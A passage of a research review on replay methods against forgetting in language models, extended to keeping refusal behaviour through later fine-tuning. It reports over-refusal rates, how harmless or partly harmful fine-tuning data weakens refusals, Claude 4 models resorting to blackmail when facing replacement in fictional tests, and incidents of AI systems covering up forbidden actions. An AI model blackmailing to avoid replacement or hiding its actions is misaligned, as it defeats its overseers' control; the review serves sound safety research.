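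The paper does not give a separate score for the people left out, but a minimum can be worked out from the averages. If the test covers both halves equally, the model got at least about 65% of first tokens right for the people left out, even if it got every rehearsed person right. If it did as well on the rehearsed half as it did when it rehearsed everyone, it would have got about 70% of first tokens and 40% of full answers right for the people left out. That is far worse than for rehearsed people, but far better than with no replay.

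Rehearsing biographies of half of the people therefore protected much of what the model knew about the other half. The biographies share sentence templates, universities, employers and parts of names, so rehearsing one person's biography probably reinforced some of what the model needed to recall another's. The researchers also stopped training once the model had learned the new biographies, and it might have forgotten more of the unrehearsed facts if training had continued.

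When the model generated its own replay examples, it kept 63% to 69% of first tokens in the same test, less than when it replayed real biographies of half the people. Poor coverage may be the reason here too, since one of the two generation methods produced such repetitive samples that few remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

The experiment has two limits as a test of the hypothesis. It covers only separate facts of one kind, and a skill such as translation may not behave like a list of facts. The researchers also did not train another copy on the half they had left out. If they had, and had scored the halves separately, the experiment would have been the two-copy test, at least for facts.

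### How Replay on Demand fills a batch

Wang and colleagues chose their replay sets before training. *Replay on Demand* describes a method that chooses during continued pretraining, by scoring old and new passages on one scale and letting them compete for places in each batch. The score is

current loss − reference loss.

For an old passage, the reference is the original pretrained model, so the score is the rise in loss since the new training began. For a new passage, the reference is a copy of the model that the researchers had already trained on only the new text until it stopped improving. The score estimates how much the model still has to learn from that passage.

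At each step, the program draws twice as many passages as the batch can hold, about half of them old and half new. It scores them all and trains on the highest-scoring half, with no quota for old or new passages. The real batches held 1,024 passages. The table shows an invented batch of four for a model learning German.

| Passage | Current loss | Reference loss | Score | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
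| German news report | 2.60 | 1.90 | 0.70 | Yes |
| German encyclopedia entry | 2.20 | 1.80 | 0.40 | Yes |
| German court ruling | 2.00 | 1.85 | 0.15 | No |
| German recipe | 1.70 | 1.65 | 0.05 | No |
| English history article | 1.90 | 1.40 | 0.50 | Yes |
| French web page | 1.35 | 1.05 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Python program | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.04 | No |
| Mathematics textbook | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | No |

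Two of the four chosen passages are old, so the replay share of this batch is 50%. The court ruling has a higher current loss than the history article, but the specialist's loss on the ruling is almost as high as the current model's, so there is little left to learn from it. The program and the textbook are not chosen because the model has barely forgotten them.

At the first step, the model is identical to the pretrained one, so every old passage scores zero and new text fills the batch. Replay increases as the model learns the new text and begins to forget the old. By the end of the real runs, replay made up 19% to 32% of each batch. Averaged over a whole run, it made up 24% for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model learning German and 16% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model doing the same.

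### Which sources stayed vulnerable

The old text came from 14 sources, including web pages, mathematics textbooks and code. For each source, the researchers measured how much the loss rose without replay and with it, then fitted a line through the 14 points. A slope of 1 would mean that replay left the differences between sources unchanged, and a slope of 0 would mean that it removed them.

When Nemotron learned German, the slope was 0.93 with a fixed replay share of 17%, 0.78 with a fixed share of 32%, and 0.39 with the adaptive method. If, without replay, the loss on one source would have risen by 0.20 more than the loss on another, that gap would shrink on average to about 0.19 and 0.16 with the two fixed mixtures, and to 0.08 with the adaptive one. The fixed mixtures reduced forgetting overall, but the sources most at risk without replay were still the worst affected.

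The adaptive method evened out the losses by replaying more often the sources that the model forgot most easily, up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the old text would imply. The more the model worsened on a source without replay, the more heavily the method tended to replay it (correlation 0.88).

The contrast was less sharp with other models. When the 9-billion-weight Qwen model learned German, the slopes were 0.50 and 0.41 with fixed replay and 0.15 with the adaptive method, so fixed replay alone removed at least half of the differences. When the same model learned legal text, excluding one multilingual source raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.69.

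Part of the adaptive method's reduction in total forgetting came from using more replay. When Nemotron learned legal text, the average loss on old text rose by 0.071 with the adaptive method, 43% less than the 0.125 rise with 10% fixed replay. But the adaptive run used 21% replay, and its rise was only 13% less than the 0.082 rise with 20% fixed replay.

### The evidence against choosing by score

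The adaptive method changes which old passages the model rehearses, when it rehearses them, and which new passages it learns from. To separate these effects, the researchers added one part of the method at a time.

The baseline used a fixed replay share and random selection. Choosing the old passages by score instead gave about the same balance between learning and forgetting. Choosing the new passages by score as well improved learning. Removing the fixed share and choosing old and new passages together by score improved learning further and substantially reduced forgetting, although the average replay share was the same.

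In the ablation, most of the benefit came from letting the replay share vary during training, which is evidence against the idea that a developer can reduce total forgetting just by picking the right old passages. The average amount of replay did not change, so the result also counts against the view that the amount of rehearsal is decisive.

The ablation does not settle the hypothesis about which abilities survive, because it reports total forgetting for each version of the method without breaking it down by source. If choosing examples by score had reduced forgetting in history but increased it in mathematics, the total could have stayed the same.

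The ablation also compared two broad selections. With about 200 old passages in each batch, random choice will regularly include every sizeable source. Wang and colleagues instead compared a complete selection with one that had large gaps. Both results could be true if coverage matters a great deal and fine adjustments within a well-covered set matter much less.

In the Qwen runs, the two replay methods differed more on some capabilities than on others. After the 9-billion-parameter model learned German, its average accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual skills fell by 6.1 percentage points with the adaptive method and 5.2 points with 17% fixed replay, even though the adaptive method had done better on the loss. The adaptive method preserved knowledge about as well as fixed replay did, but it preserved less of the model's reasoning and mathematics.

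The hypothesis would predict this pattern, because world knowledge made up most of what the adaptive method replayed in the Qwen runs. This is only weak evidence, since the runs also differed in timing and in their choice of new passages, and the researchers ran each condition once. *Replay on Demand* offers another explanation. Qwen's pretraining data is not public, so the researchers used Nemotron's, and a model can lower its loss on unfamiliar text by learning it rather than recovering what it used to know.

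### Forecasting what a model will forget

Choosing replay examples by their expected benefit is an older idea. In 2019, Aljundi and colleagues proposed maximally interfered retrieval, which takes a trial step on the new data, measures how much the loss on each stored example would rise, and replays the examples with the largest increases. These are roughly the stored examples whose gradients conflict most with those of the new data.

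*An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that saves computation by skipping the trial step and instead comparing each example's current loss with its original loss. In the paper's experiments, which fine-tuned models on particular tasks, this version did no better than random selection when both used the same amount of computation. *Replay on Demand* later used the same loss comparison to score old text.

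Part of the reason is that scoring takes computation. Bai and colleagues estimate that scoring an example takes a third of the computation of training on it. If a method scores two old examples for each one it keeps, it can train on only 60% as many examples as random selection can with the same computation. The runs in *Replay on Demand* matched the number of training tokens but not the computation spent on scoring. By the same estimate, its scoring adds about two-thirds to the computation for each step, not counting the computation for training the specialist.

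Methods that chose a subset of the old data before fine-tuning began did worst in these experiments. They could not take the new task into account, so they could not predict what it would damage.

Developers can use a smaller model to predict what a larger one will forget, which takes less compute. *Replay on Demand* recorded the batches that the adaptive method chose for a 4-billion-weight Qwen model learning German, then trained a 35-billion-weight model on the same sequence. The larger model's loss on old text rose by 0.024, compared with 0.483 without replay and 0.027 with 32% fixed replay. Evidently, the small model's forgetting was a usable guide to the large one's. This is consistent with the rival view that the model and the new task largely determine which skills are at risk. But rehearsal can still preserve a skill that is at risk.

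### Rehearsing what the model newly gets wrong

Bai and colleagues found a selection rule that beat random choice with the same amount of computation. It targets old examples that the model used to get right and now gets wrong, which they call collateral damage. They tested it on three small models. One judged whether one sentence follows from another and was then trained on scientific statements. Another answered general questions and was then trained on biology, and the third translated 50 languages into English and was then trained on Danish.

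The method avoids scoring every example by dividing the old data into groups, for instance by language. The replayed examples pass through the model during training anyway, so the program can count how many in each group have gone wrong at no extra cost. It then replays more from the groups with the highest rates of damage. If 30 of 100 replayed French sentences had gone wrong and 5 of 100 German ones, any given French sentence would be six times as likely as a German one to appear in the next round. (For translation, a sentence counts as wrong if its loss has risen past a set threshold.)

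In all three tests, models that performed equally well on the new task kept more of the old one with this method than with random replay. The results are averages over five or ten runs. The method replayed at least twice as many damaged examples as random selection did. It does not depend on labels in the data, because automatically clustered groups worked about as well.

The losses were also more even across groups than with random replay. This supports the hypothesis more directly than *Replay on Demand* does. With the same kind of new data and the same computing budget, changing which old examples the model rehearsed changed which parts of the old task it kept.

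However, these groups all come from a single task, and the models were far smaller than a modern assistant. Grouping can also hide a loss. If refusals made up 1% of a group of conversations and the model lost all of them, the group's rate of damage would rise by only one percentage point. Bai and colleagues warn that their method may introduce biases that overall performance on the old task would not reveal, and say its effect on small subgroups needs further study.

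### Spaced repetition

*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applied a schedule designed for human learners to continued pretraining. Each passage has its own review date. When a passage comes up for review, the program grades the model from 0 to 5 based on its perplexity on the passage (the exponential of the loss). A perplexity below 50 gets a 5, and 5,000 or more gets a 0.

A passage graded below 3 returns at the next step. Otherwise, the first two gaps are 1 and 6 steps, and each later gap is the previous one multiplied by an ease factor. The factor starts at 2.5 and rises by 0.1 after every grade of 5, so a passage that always earns a 5 returns after gaps of 1, 6, 17 and then 50 steps. Like the brain in the satellite experiment, the schedule prioritises what the learner knows least well.

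The table compares the schedule to random replay, both at a nominal replay share of 20%. The first two result columns show accuracy on questions about old Wikipedia articles, and the third on school mathematics problems.

| Training | TinyLlama, old articles | Llama 3B, old articles | Llama 3B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.3% | 50.2% | 77.6% |
| No replay | 11.7% | 43.0% | 38.8% |
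| Random replay | 25.2% | 46.2% | 6.8% |
| Spaced repetition | 49.0% | 51.6% | 76.7% |

Atreya and colleagues conclude that scheduling, not the amount of replay, produced the improvement. They also tested a rule that always replayed the old passages with the highest perplexity. With this rule, TinyLlama learned the new material better than with any other method but scored only 27.4% on old articles. Replaying the hardest passages so often apparently left too little replay for those of middling difficulty.

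The scheduler chose the new passages as well as the old ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing which examples to replay. Guessing would score about 25% on the four-option Wikipedia questions, so a score of 11.7% suggests that TinyLlama had stopped answering in the required format. The schedule may therefore have preserved its ability to answer in that format as much as its knowledge of the articles.

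The results also depended on the replay share in an unusual way. With spaced repetition, TinyLlama scored 49.6% on old articles at a replay share of 20%, but only 20% to 28% at the six other shares tested, which ranged from 5% to 95%. If better selection caused the gain, the score would normally change more gradually with the replay share.

The grades may have differed little between passages. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a loss of about 3.9, while in *Replay on Demand* the original models had average losses of 0.4 to 1.6 on the main categories of old text. If Atreya and colleagues' passages were similarly easy, most would have received top grades and followed nearly the same schedule.

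The mathematics scores are the hardest to explain. The training texts were encyclopedia articles and code, not mathematics problems, so spaced repetition cannot have preserved the skill by rehearsing mathematics. Random replay lowered the score far below the score without replay, which did not happen in the other studies of continued pretraining. The researchers trained the model once under each condition and say that confirming the result would take several independent runs.

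### Choosing when to replay

In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of replay rather than the choice of examples. They fine-tuned models on a series of up to 15 language tasks and kept 2% of the data from each for replay. They replayed this data at growing intervals, on "days" 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on, with days measured by how much the model changes rather than by the number of training steps.

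The program defines one day as the total distance that the trained weights move during the first 24 steps of a task. If that distance were 3, it would replay old examples when the running total reached 3, 6, 12, 21 and 45, which are days 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15. A model that changes quickly therefore replays old examples sooner. During each replay, a penalty also holds the weights near their values at the end of the previous task. The penalty is stronger when the weights have recently been moving fast.

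With this method, a 600-million-parameter Qwen model averaged 69.4% accuracy at the end of the 15-task benchmark, compared with 64.5% for replay at fixed intervals and 77.8% for training on all the tasks together. An earlier method that also used growing intervals reached 68.1%. The comparison with fixed intervals doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of the penalty. Still, the result agrees with the ablation in *Replay on Demand* that developers can reduce forgetting by changing when they replay examples, without choosing better ones.

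### Protecting named capabilities

All of these rules respond to forgetting in the data they are given, but a developer may instead want to name the capabilities that must not get worse. *DynaMiCS* (Gualdoni, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) treats fine-tuning as a problem with constraints, in which the model should improve in some domains while its loss in others stays below a reference level. The protected domains can include general knowledge, instruction following and safety evaluations.

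Their method uses short trial runs to estimate how each dataset affects each domain, then sets the mixture accordingly and repeats the process as training continues. Suppose that a step on medical data raises the loss on a safety test by 0.04, and a step on general conversations lowers it by 0.02. If the effects simply add up and a fraction w of the mixture is medical, the safety loss changes by

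0.04w − 0.02(1 − w).

This is zero when w is one-third, so medical data can make up at most a third of the mixture without raising the safety loss. The limit might change later in training, when the same data could have different effects.

The method makes explicit what the developer has chosen to preserve, but it protects only what the chosen tests measure. For example, a model could keep a low loss on a set of standard refusals while losing the ability to recognise an unusual harmful request. The method also places no constraint on domains the developer doesn't list.

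The composition of the new data also affects a model's capabilities. *DynamixSFT* (2025) reports that one group of data mixtures for instruction tuning improved knowledge and reasoning, while another improved code and mathematics. This result concerns what a model gains from post-training, not which older abilities it keeps.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies withheld one capability from rehearsal during alignment fine-tuning while keeping everything else equal. The table shows how close each one came to that test.

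| Study | Kind of training | Did only the old examples differ? | Separate scores for old abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Continued pretraining | Yes | Not for the people left out |
| *Replay on Demand*, ablation | Continued pretraining | Yes, in one comparison | No |
| Atreya and colleagues | Continued pretraining | No, the new examples did too | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues | Task fine-tuning | Yes, at equal computing cost | Yes, by group |
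| Feng and colleagues | Task fine-tuning | No, timing and a penalty differed | Yes, by task |

The clothing experiment by Saxena and colleagues met both conditions, but it used a small image network. Developers of large models may have run similar experiments without calling them tests of rehearsal, since they commonly leave one source out of a training mixture to find out what it contributes.

Results from continued pretraining may not apply to alignment fine-tuning. In continued pretraining, a model is trained on billions of tokens of new text, and the main danger is that it overwrites old knowledge. Alignment fine-tuning uses less data and mostly changes how the model responds, so a skill may disappear from its answers while the underlying knowledge remains. Alignment fine-tuning may also train the model largely on its own answers, which limits forgetting even without replay.

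The two-copy test would be simple to design for alignment fine-tuning. One copy could rehearse Japanese but not chemistry, and the other the reverse. Suppose the first scored 80% on Japanese and 60% on chemistry, while the second scored 70% and 75%. Each copy would be ahead on the subject it had rehearsed, by 10 points in Japanese and 15 in chemistry. If one copy had merely changed less during training, it would probably be ahead on both.

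The experiment would need two skills that the alignment data does not already exercise. Refusal would be a poor choice because alignment fine-tuning teaches it directly. The researchers would also need several runs of each copy to measure chance variation, and a third copy trained without replay to check whether the skills fade. If the third copy kept its Japanese, the experiment could not show whether rehearsing Japanese made a difference.

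## Can rehearsal keep safety behaviour through later fine-tuning?

Further fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, just as it can weaken any other skill learned earlier. Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which may contain nothing harmful but also no refusals. Mixing in a few hundred safety examples can prevent most of the damage. But depending on the loss function, the same examples can either preserve the model's original behaviour or make it far more cautious than it was before.

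### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning an aligned model on ordinary, harmless data can make it more likely to help with harmful requests. Researchers measure this with the harmful compliance rate, often called the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils.

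Later fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour partly through ordinary forgetting. If the new data contains no refusals, nothing in the loss opposes a change that weakens them. The new examples also consistently show the model doing what the user asked. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), Ung and colleagues found that safety suffered more when models were trained on a task after safety training than before it.

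Refusals may also be unusually fragile. Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that alignment mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. The model usually continues as it began, refusing after an apology or helping after agreement. If fine-tuning lowers the share of harmful requests that a model starts by refusing from 95% to 60%, the model will go along with about 40% of them instead of 5%, even if nothing else about it has changed.

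The damage varies greatly with the task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks. The model complied with 66% of harmful requests after training on school mathematics and 46% after Python programming, but only 6% after learning to judge whether film reviews were positive.

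These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning on answers the model didn't write, the method that also caused the most forgetting of other skills. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts might weaken refusals less.

### Two ways to use the same safety examples

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested two kinds of rehearsal separately and together. They used LoRA to fine-tune instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each on three tasks in turn: completing Python code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. They added the same 500 safety examples to every task, so replay made up 9% of the examples for each task.

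The safety examples consisted of 350 harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The harmless ones resembled harmful ones, to discourage the model from refusing everything that sounds dangerous. Training minimised

total loss = task loss + β × loss on the supplied answers + α × change in the logits,

where β sets the strength of ordinary next-token replay and α the strength of logit distillation. The change in the logits is the average squared difference between the model's current raw scores and the original model's. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions of the training, all with the same new data.

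Suppose the original model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 80% of the time. Training on a supplied refusal pushes that rate towards 100%. If training on the new task lowers the rate to 50%, logit distillation raises it back towards 80% but not beyond it.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured harmful compliance on 240 direct requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. They also measured the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, on 500 difficult cases from OR-Bench-hard. The table gives averages over three task orders.

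| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No safety signal | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Logit distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Plain fine-tuning made both models less likely to refuse requests, whether harmful or harmless. Llama became more than six times as likely to fulfil a harmful request. It also stopped refusing most of the harmless ones, so testing only for over-refusal would have made the model look better.

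Logit distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour. Llama still gave few harmful answers and a great many needless refusals, and Mistral still fulfilled about half of the harmful requests. Training on the supplied answers almost stopped Mistral from fulfilling harmful requests, but it then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless ones, five times as many as before.

The same buffer can therefore preserve old behaviour or train in new behaviour, depending on the loss. The effect of replay also depended on the loss in the Verilog experiment, which used ordinary text.

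The result is more striking because the researchers kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused and harmless ones that it already answered. The supplied answers were therefore not correcting mistakes, although they did replace the model's own wording with someone else's. After training, Mistral also refused harmful requests that it used to fulfil, as well as some harmless ones.

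Several checks support the result. The models learned the new tasks about equally well in every version, so differences in how much they learned can't explain the differences in safety. Mistral's average code-completion score, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1. In a control where the safety examples took up space in the training batches but contributed nothing to the loss, harmful compliance was within about three points of plain fine-tuning. Repeating one task order with three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a smaller test with a Gemma model.

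The tests used only direct requests, not optimised attacks or long conversations designed to get around refusals. Automated judges scored every answer, and nobody checked their scores for errors. The buffer size and the strength of each signal were also fixed, so a weaker signal from the supplied answers might have given a better balance.

### The order of the tasks

Without rehearsal, harmful compliance rose in all six possible task orders, ending between 19.6% and 52.1% for Llama and between 57.9% and 76.2% for Mistral. The rate was highest when science questions were the last task. Llama's rate was 10.4% immediately after it learned science questions as the first task, but averaged 47.7% when it learned them last.

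A developer therefore can't judge how dangerous a dataset is by fine-tuning a fresh model on it once, since the effect depends on the model's earlier fine-tuning. Not every round of fine-tuning makes a model less safe. In one sequence, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during fine-tuning on code completion, though it stayed above the original 52.1%.

Using both safety signals brought harmful compliance below the original level in all six orders for both models. It averaged 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama. On another set of harmful requests, however, Llama ended slightly above its original rate, at 4.7% compared with 4.1%.

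### Changing the mix of safety examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also varied the contents of the buffer. The standard buffer held 500 requests, 70% harmful and 30% harmless. They used another of the same size, split equally, to train Mistral with both signals in two of the task orders.

| Task order | Buffer | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, German, code | 70:30 | 8.3% | 58.8% |
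| Science, German, code | 50:50 | 13.8% | 48.0% |
| German, code, science | 70:30 | 6.7% | 64.6% |
| German, code, science | 50:50 | 7.9% | 50.0% |

This is close to the two-copy test because only the selection of rehearsed examples changed, while their number, the new data and the loss stayed the same. Rehearsing more harmless examples reduced needless refusals, and rehearsing fewer harmful ones made harmful answers somewhat more common, as the hypothesis predicts.

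The evidence comes from one model and two task orders, each run once. Over-refusal fell by 11 and 15 points, which is well outside the variation between random seeds that the researchers saw elsewhere (a standard deviation of about 4 points). The rise in harmful compliance is less certain. In the second order, it amounts to three more harmful answers out of 240.

The comparison also tells us more about adding behaviour than about keeping it. Even with the balanced buffer, Mistral refused about half of the difficult harmless requests, up from 13% before fine-tuning. The choice of examples determined how far the model moved from its original behaviour, but neither choice preserved it. Repeating the comparison with logit distillation alone could test preservation.

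### The internal refusal direction

Checking a model's behaviour takes many test requests, so looking inside the model instead would be convenient. Arditi and colleagues suggested a way to do this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They averaged a model's internal activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. When they removed this direction from 13 open models, the models almost stopped refusing.

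If refusals depend on this direction, fine-tuning might be safe as long as it doesn't change the direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far fine-tuning rotated it, using the cosine between the old and new directions. A cosine of 1 means no rotation, and 0 means the two are at right angles.

| Mistral training | Cosine with original direction | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No safety signal | 0.737 | 69.6% |
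| Supplied answers | 0.718 | 1.0% |
| Logit distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% |

Plain fine-tuning and the supplied answers rotated the direction by almost the same amount, but plain fine-tuning produced the least safe model and the supplied answers produced the safest. Distillation preserved the direction almost perfectly, yet the model still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests. The cosine is a reasonable sign of how much the model's handling of requests has changed, but not of whether it has improved.

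In Llama, training on the supplied answers also changed how the model produces refusals. Removing the direction from the original model eliminated 69% of its refusals. After training on the supplied answers, removing a newly measured direction eliminated only 6%. The researchers looked at one layer, so the refusals may depend on a different direction or a different part of the network. Monitoring a single direction for lost safety could miss that kind of reorganisation.

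### Starting from a safer model

Logit distillation looks far more effective in *Unforgotten Safety*, where it kept harmful compliance below 1%, because it copied a safer model. Alssum and colleagues had just trained theirs on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado started with a Mistral model that was already unsafe.

Alssum and colleagues treated safety as the first task a model learns and the user's data as the second, then compared standard methods for reducing forgetting. The table shows compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data.

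| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Logit distillation on safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Matching internal activity on the new data | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Merging weights | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

Gradient projection uses stored safety examples without training on them. The program computes their gradient, g_safe, and compares it with the gradient of the new data, g_new. If their dot product is negative, the two interfere, and the program replaces g_new with

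g_new − (g_new · g_safe / |g_safe|²) · g_safe.

With g_new = (3, −1) and g_safe = (0, 2), their dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The step still moves the first weight as the new task requires, but it no longer moves the second weight in the direction that harms safety.

The weight penalty did badly on mathematics, where the danger was greatest. It also cut the model's success rate at programming from 20.7% to 8.5%, while logit distillation cut it only to 18.9%. As with invented biographies, penalising changes to the weights protected the behaviour less than rehearsing it did.

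Matching internal activity on the new data worked surprisingly well. It protected refusals in all three tasks, using only the prompts of the new task and no safety examples. Phan and colleagues had warned that a penalty measured on the current prompts, like this one, may fail to protect other skills.

That protection weakened sharply as the share of harmful data grew. The researchers replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful requests and answers, as a malicious customer might. Harmful compliance was still only 2.7% with 10% harmful data, but rose to 55.6% with 20%. Gradient projection had already weakened at 10%, where compliance reached 16.6%. Logit distillation on safety examples held compliance to 4.8% even when 30% of the data was harmful, compared with 84.8% without protection.

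The number of safety examples mattered little. When 10% of the training data was harmful, harmful compliance was 2.3% with 250 safety examples in the buffer and 3.5% with 50. A few dozen examples, about 1% of the training data, produced most of the effect. This is evidence against the view that the amount of rehearsal determines which behaviours a model keeps, at least for a behaviour as uniform as refusing a direct request.

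Rehearsal again came with more needless refusals. In the same setting, the distilled model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model and 3.0% for the model that matched internal activity. The unprotected model is a poor baseline because it refused almost no requests of any kind. Some of the 14.4% may be refusals the safety-trained model already made, which distillation would have preserved along with the useful ones.

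### Safety examples from the model itself

Both experiments used a public collection of safety examples, which may not suit every model. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the model write its own examples. They prompted it to recall requests it would have refused in each of 38 areas of concern, such as fraud and privacy, then collected its answers to those requests. They removed near-duplicates and irrelevant requests, and mixed the rest into the fine-tuning data at a share of 10%.

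Fang and colleagues also used a separate safety model to flag unsafe answers, usually less than 10% of the total. They had the model itself write refusals to replace these answers, then sampled the corrected cases heavily, so that they made up half of the safety examples where there were enough of them.

The table shows the average share of harmful answers on four safety tests after fine-tuning on one of five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. AEGIS and BeaverTails are public safety datasets. The figures for the original models come from a separate evaluation and are only roughly comparable.

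| Model | Original | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | Self-generated, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

Using the wrong safety data was worse than using none. Fang and colleagues attribute the effect of BeaverTails to low-quality or noisy examples. The cleaner AEGIS data helped three models but harmed OLMo 2, which was already very safe. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four whose original safety data is public. With that data replayed, 0.6% of its answers were harmful, about the same as with the model's own corrected examples.

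Fang and colleagues conclude that the generated data is a good substitute for the original. It was closer to OLMo 2's real safety data than three public datasets were on average, but not especially close. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its requests scored 0.46 and its answers 0.65, compared with averages of 0.29 and 0.24 for the public datasets. The comparison of safety performance is also a weak test, because OLMo 2 had lost so little safety behaviour that there was hardly any to restore.

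For Llama 3, the corrections did nearly all the work:

| Safety examples mixed in | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3% |
| The model's own, unfiltered | 5.9% |
| Filtered, with unsafe answers removed | 5.0% |
| Filtered, with unsafe answers turned into refusals | 0.6% |

Self-generated replay alone barely protected Llama 3's safety behaviour. The model's unfiltered samples included its existing mistakes, so replay rehearsed those too. Removing the unsafe answers helped only a little. The large gain came from teaching the model to refuse requests it had previously fulfilled, which goes beyond rehearsing what it already did. The model had handled these requests wrongly from the start, whereas Bai and colleagues targeted examples that a model newly gets wrong.

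The last two rows also broadly support the hypothesis. The new data and the replay share were the same in both, but the choice of safety examples made an eightfold difference. As in the buffer-ratio test, however, the better selection improved on the original model instead of preserving its behaviour.

Raising the share of safety data from 10% to 30% while fine-tuning Llama 3 on mathematics increased the rate of harmful answers on one test from 0.9% to 8.1%. Fang and colleagues suggest that so much extra safety data makes the model worse at distinguishing safe from unsafe. The larger samples may also have included easier cases because the corrected ones ran out.

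The main results include harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal, which was the main drawback of supplied refusals in Mistral. Teaching a model to refuse borderline requests could easily cause over-refusal too. One of the requests that Fang and colleagues counted as a failure was for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel, which many people would consider harmless. Safety data also impaired Mistral's new learning. Its accuracy on a test of working out what pronouns refer to was 73%, compared with 82% without the safety data.

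### Do rehearsed examples generalise?

A buffer can hold only a small sample of the situations in which a model should behave well. Learning to refuse some direct requests seems to generalise easily to others. After training on the supplied answers, Mistral fulfilled at most 2% of the requests in each of three further test sets. It is less clear whether such examples protect behaviour in quite different situations.

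Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they acted as autonomous agents and faced replacement. Nearly all of the safety training at the time had been chat without tools. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in fiction.

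The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to those in the test. About 10,000 examples of the model behaving properly reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as many of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits.

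A very different dataset, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas they face, did better. The model answers carefully, based on Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act and why. It doesn't have to make the decision itself and has no tools to use. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result that had taken 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better in a broader audit.

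The quality of the answers mattered more than their subject, and a list of the topics in the safety dataset would not have shown the difference in quality. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as without any of the training.

More varied training data also helped. The researchers took ordinary harmful chat requests and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Training on these reduced misconduct in the agent tests faster than training on the plain requests alone. This suggests that filling a replay buffer with a few hundred refusals in the same chat format may be a poor way to protect a model's safe behaviour as an agent.

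Others at Anthropic are more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also cites recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both accounts can be true, because the first describes the best of many datasets and Lindsey describes how alignment training often turns out.

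Training against a particular failure can also improve behaviour more broadly than the blackmail experiments suggest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods improved scores on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and behaviour in longer conversations, and they also worked on larger models. The agents worked on several benchmarks at once for each problem, which may have made narrow fixes less likely.

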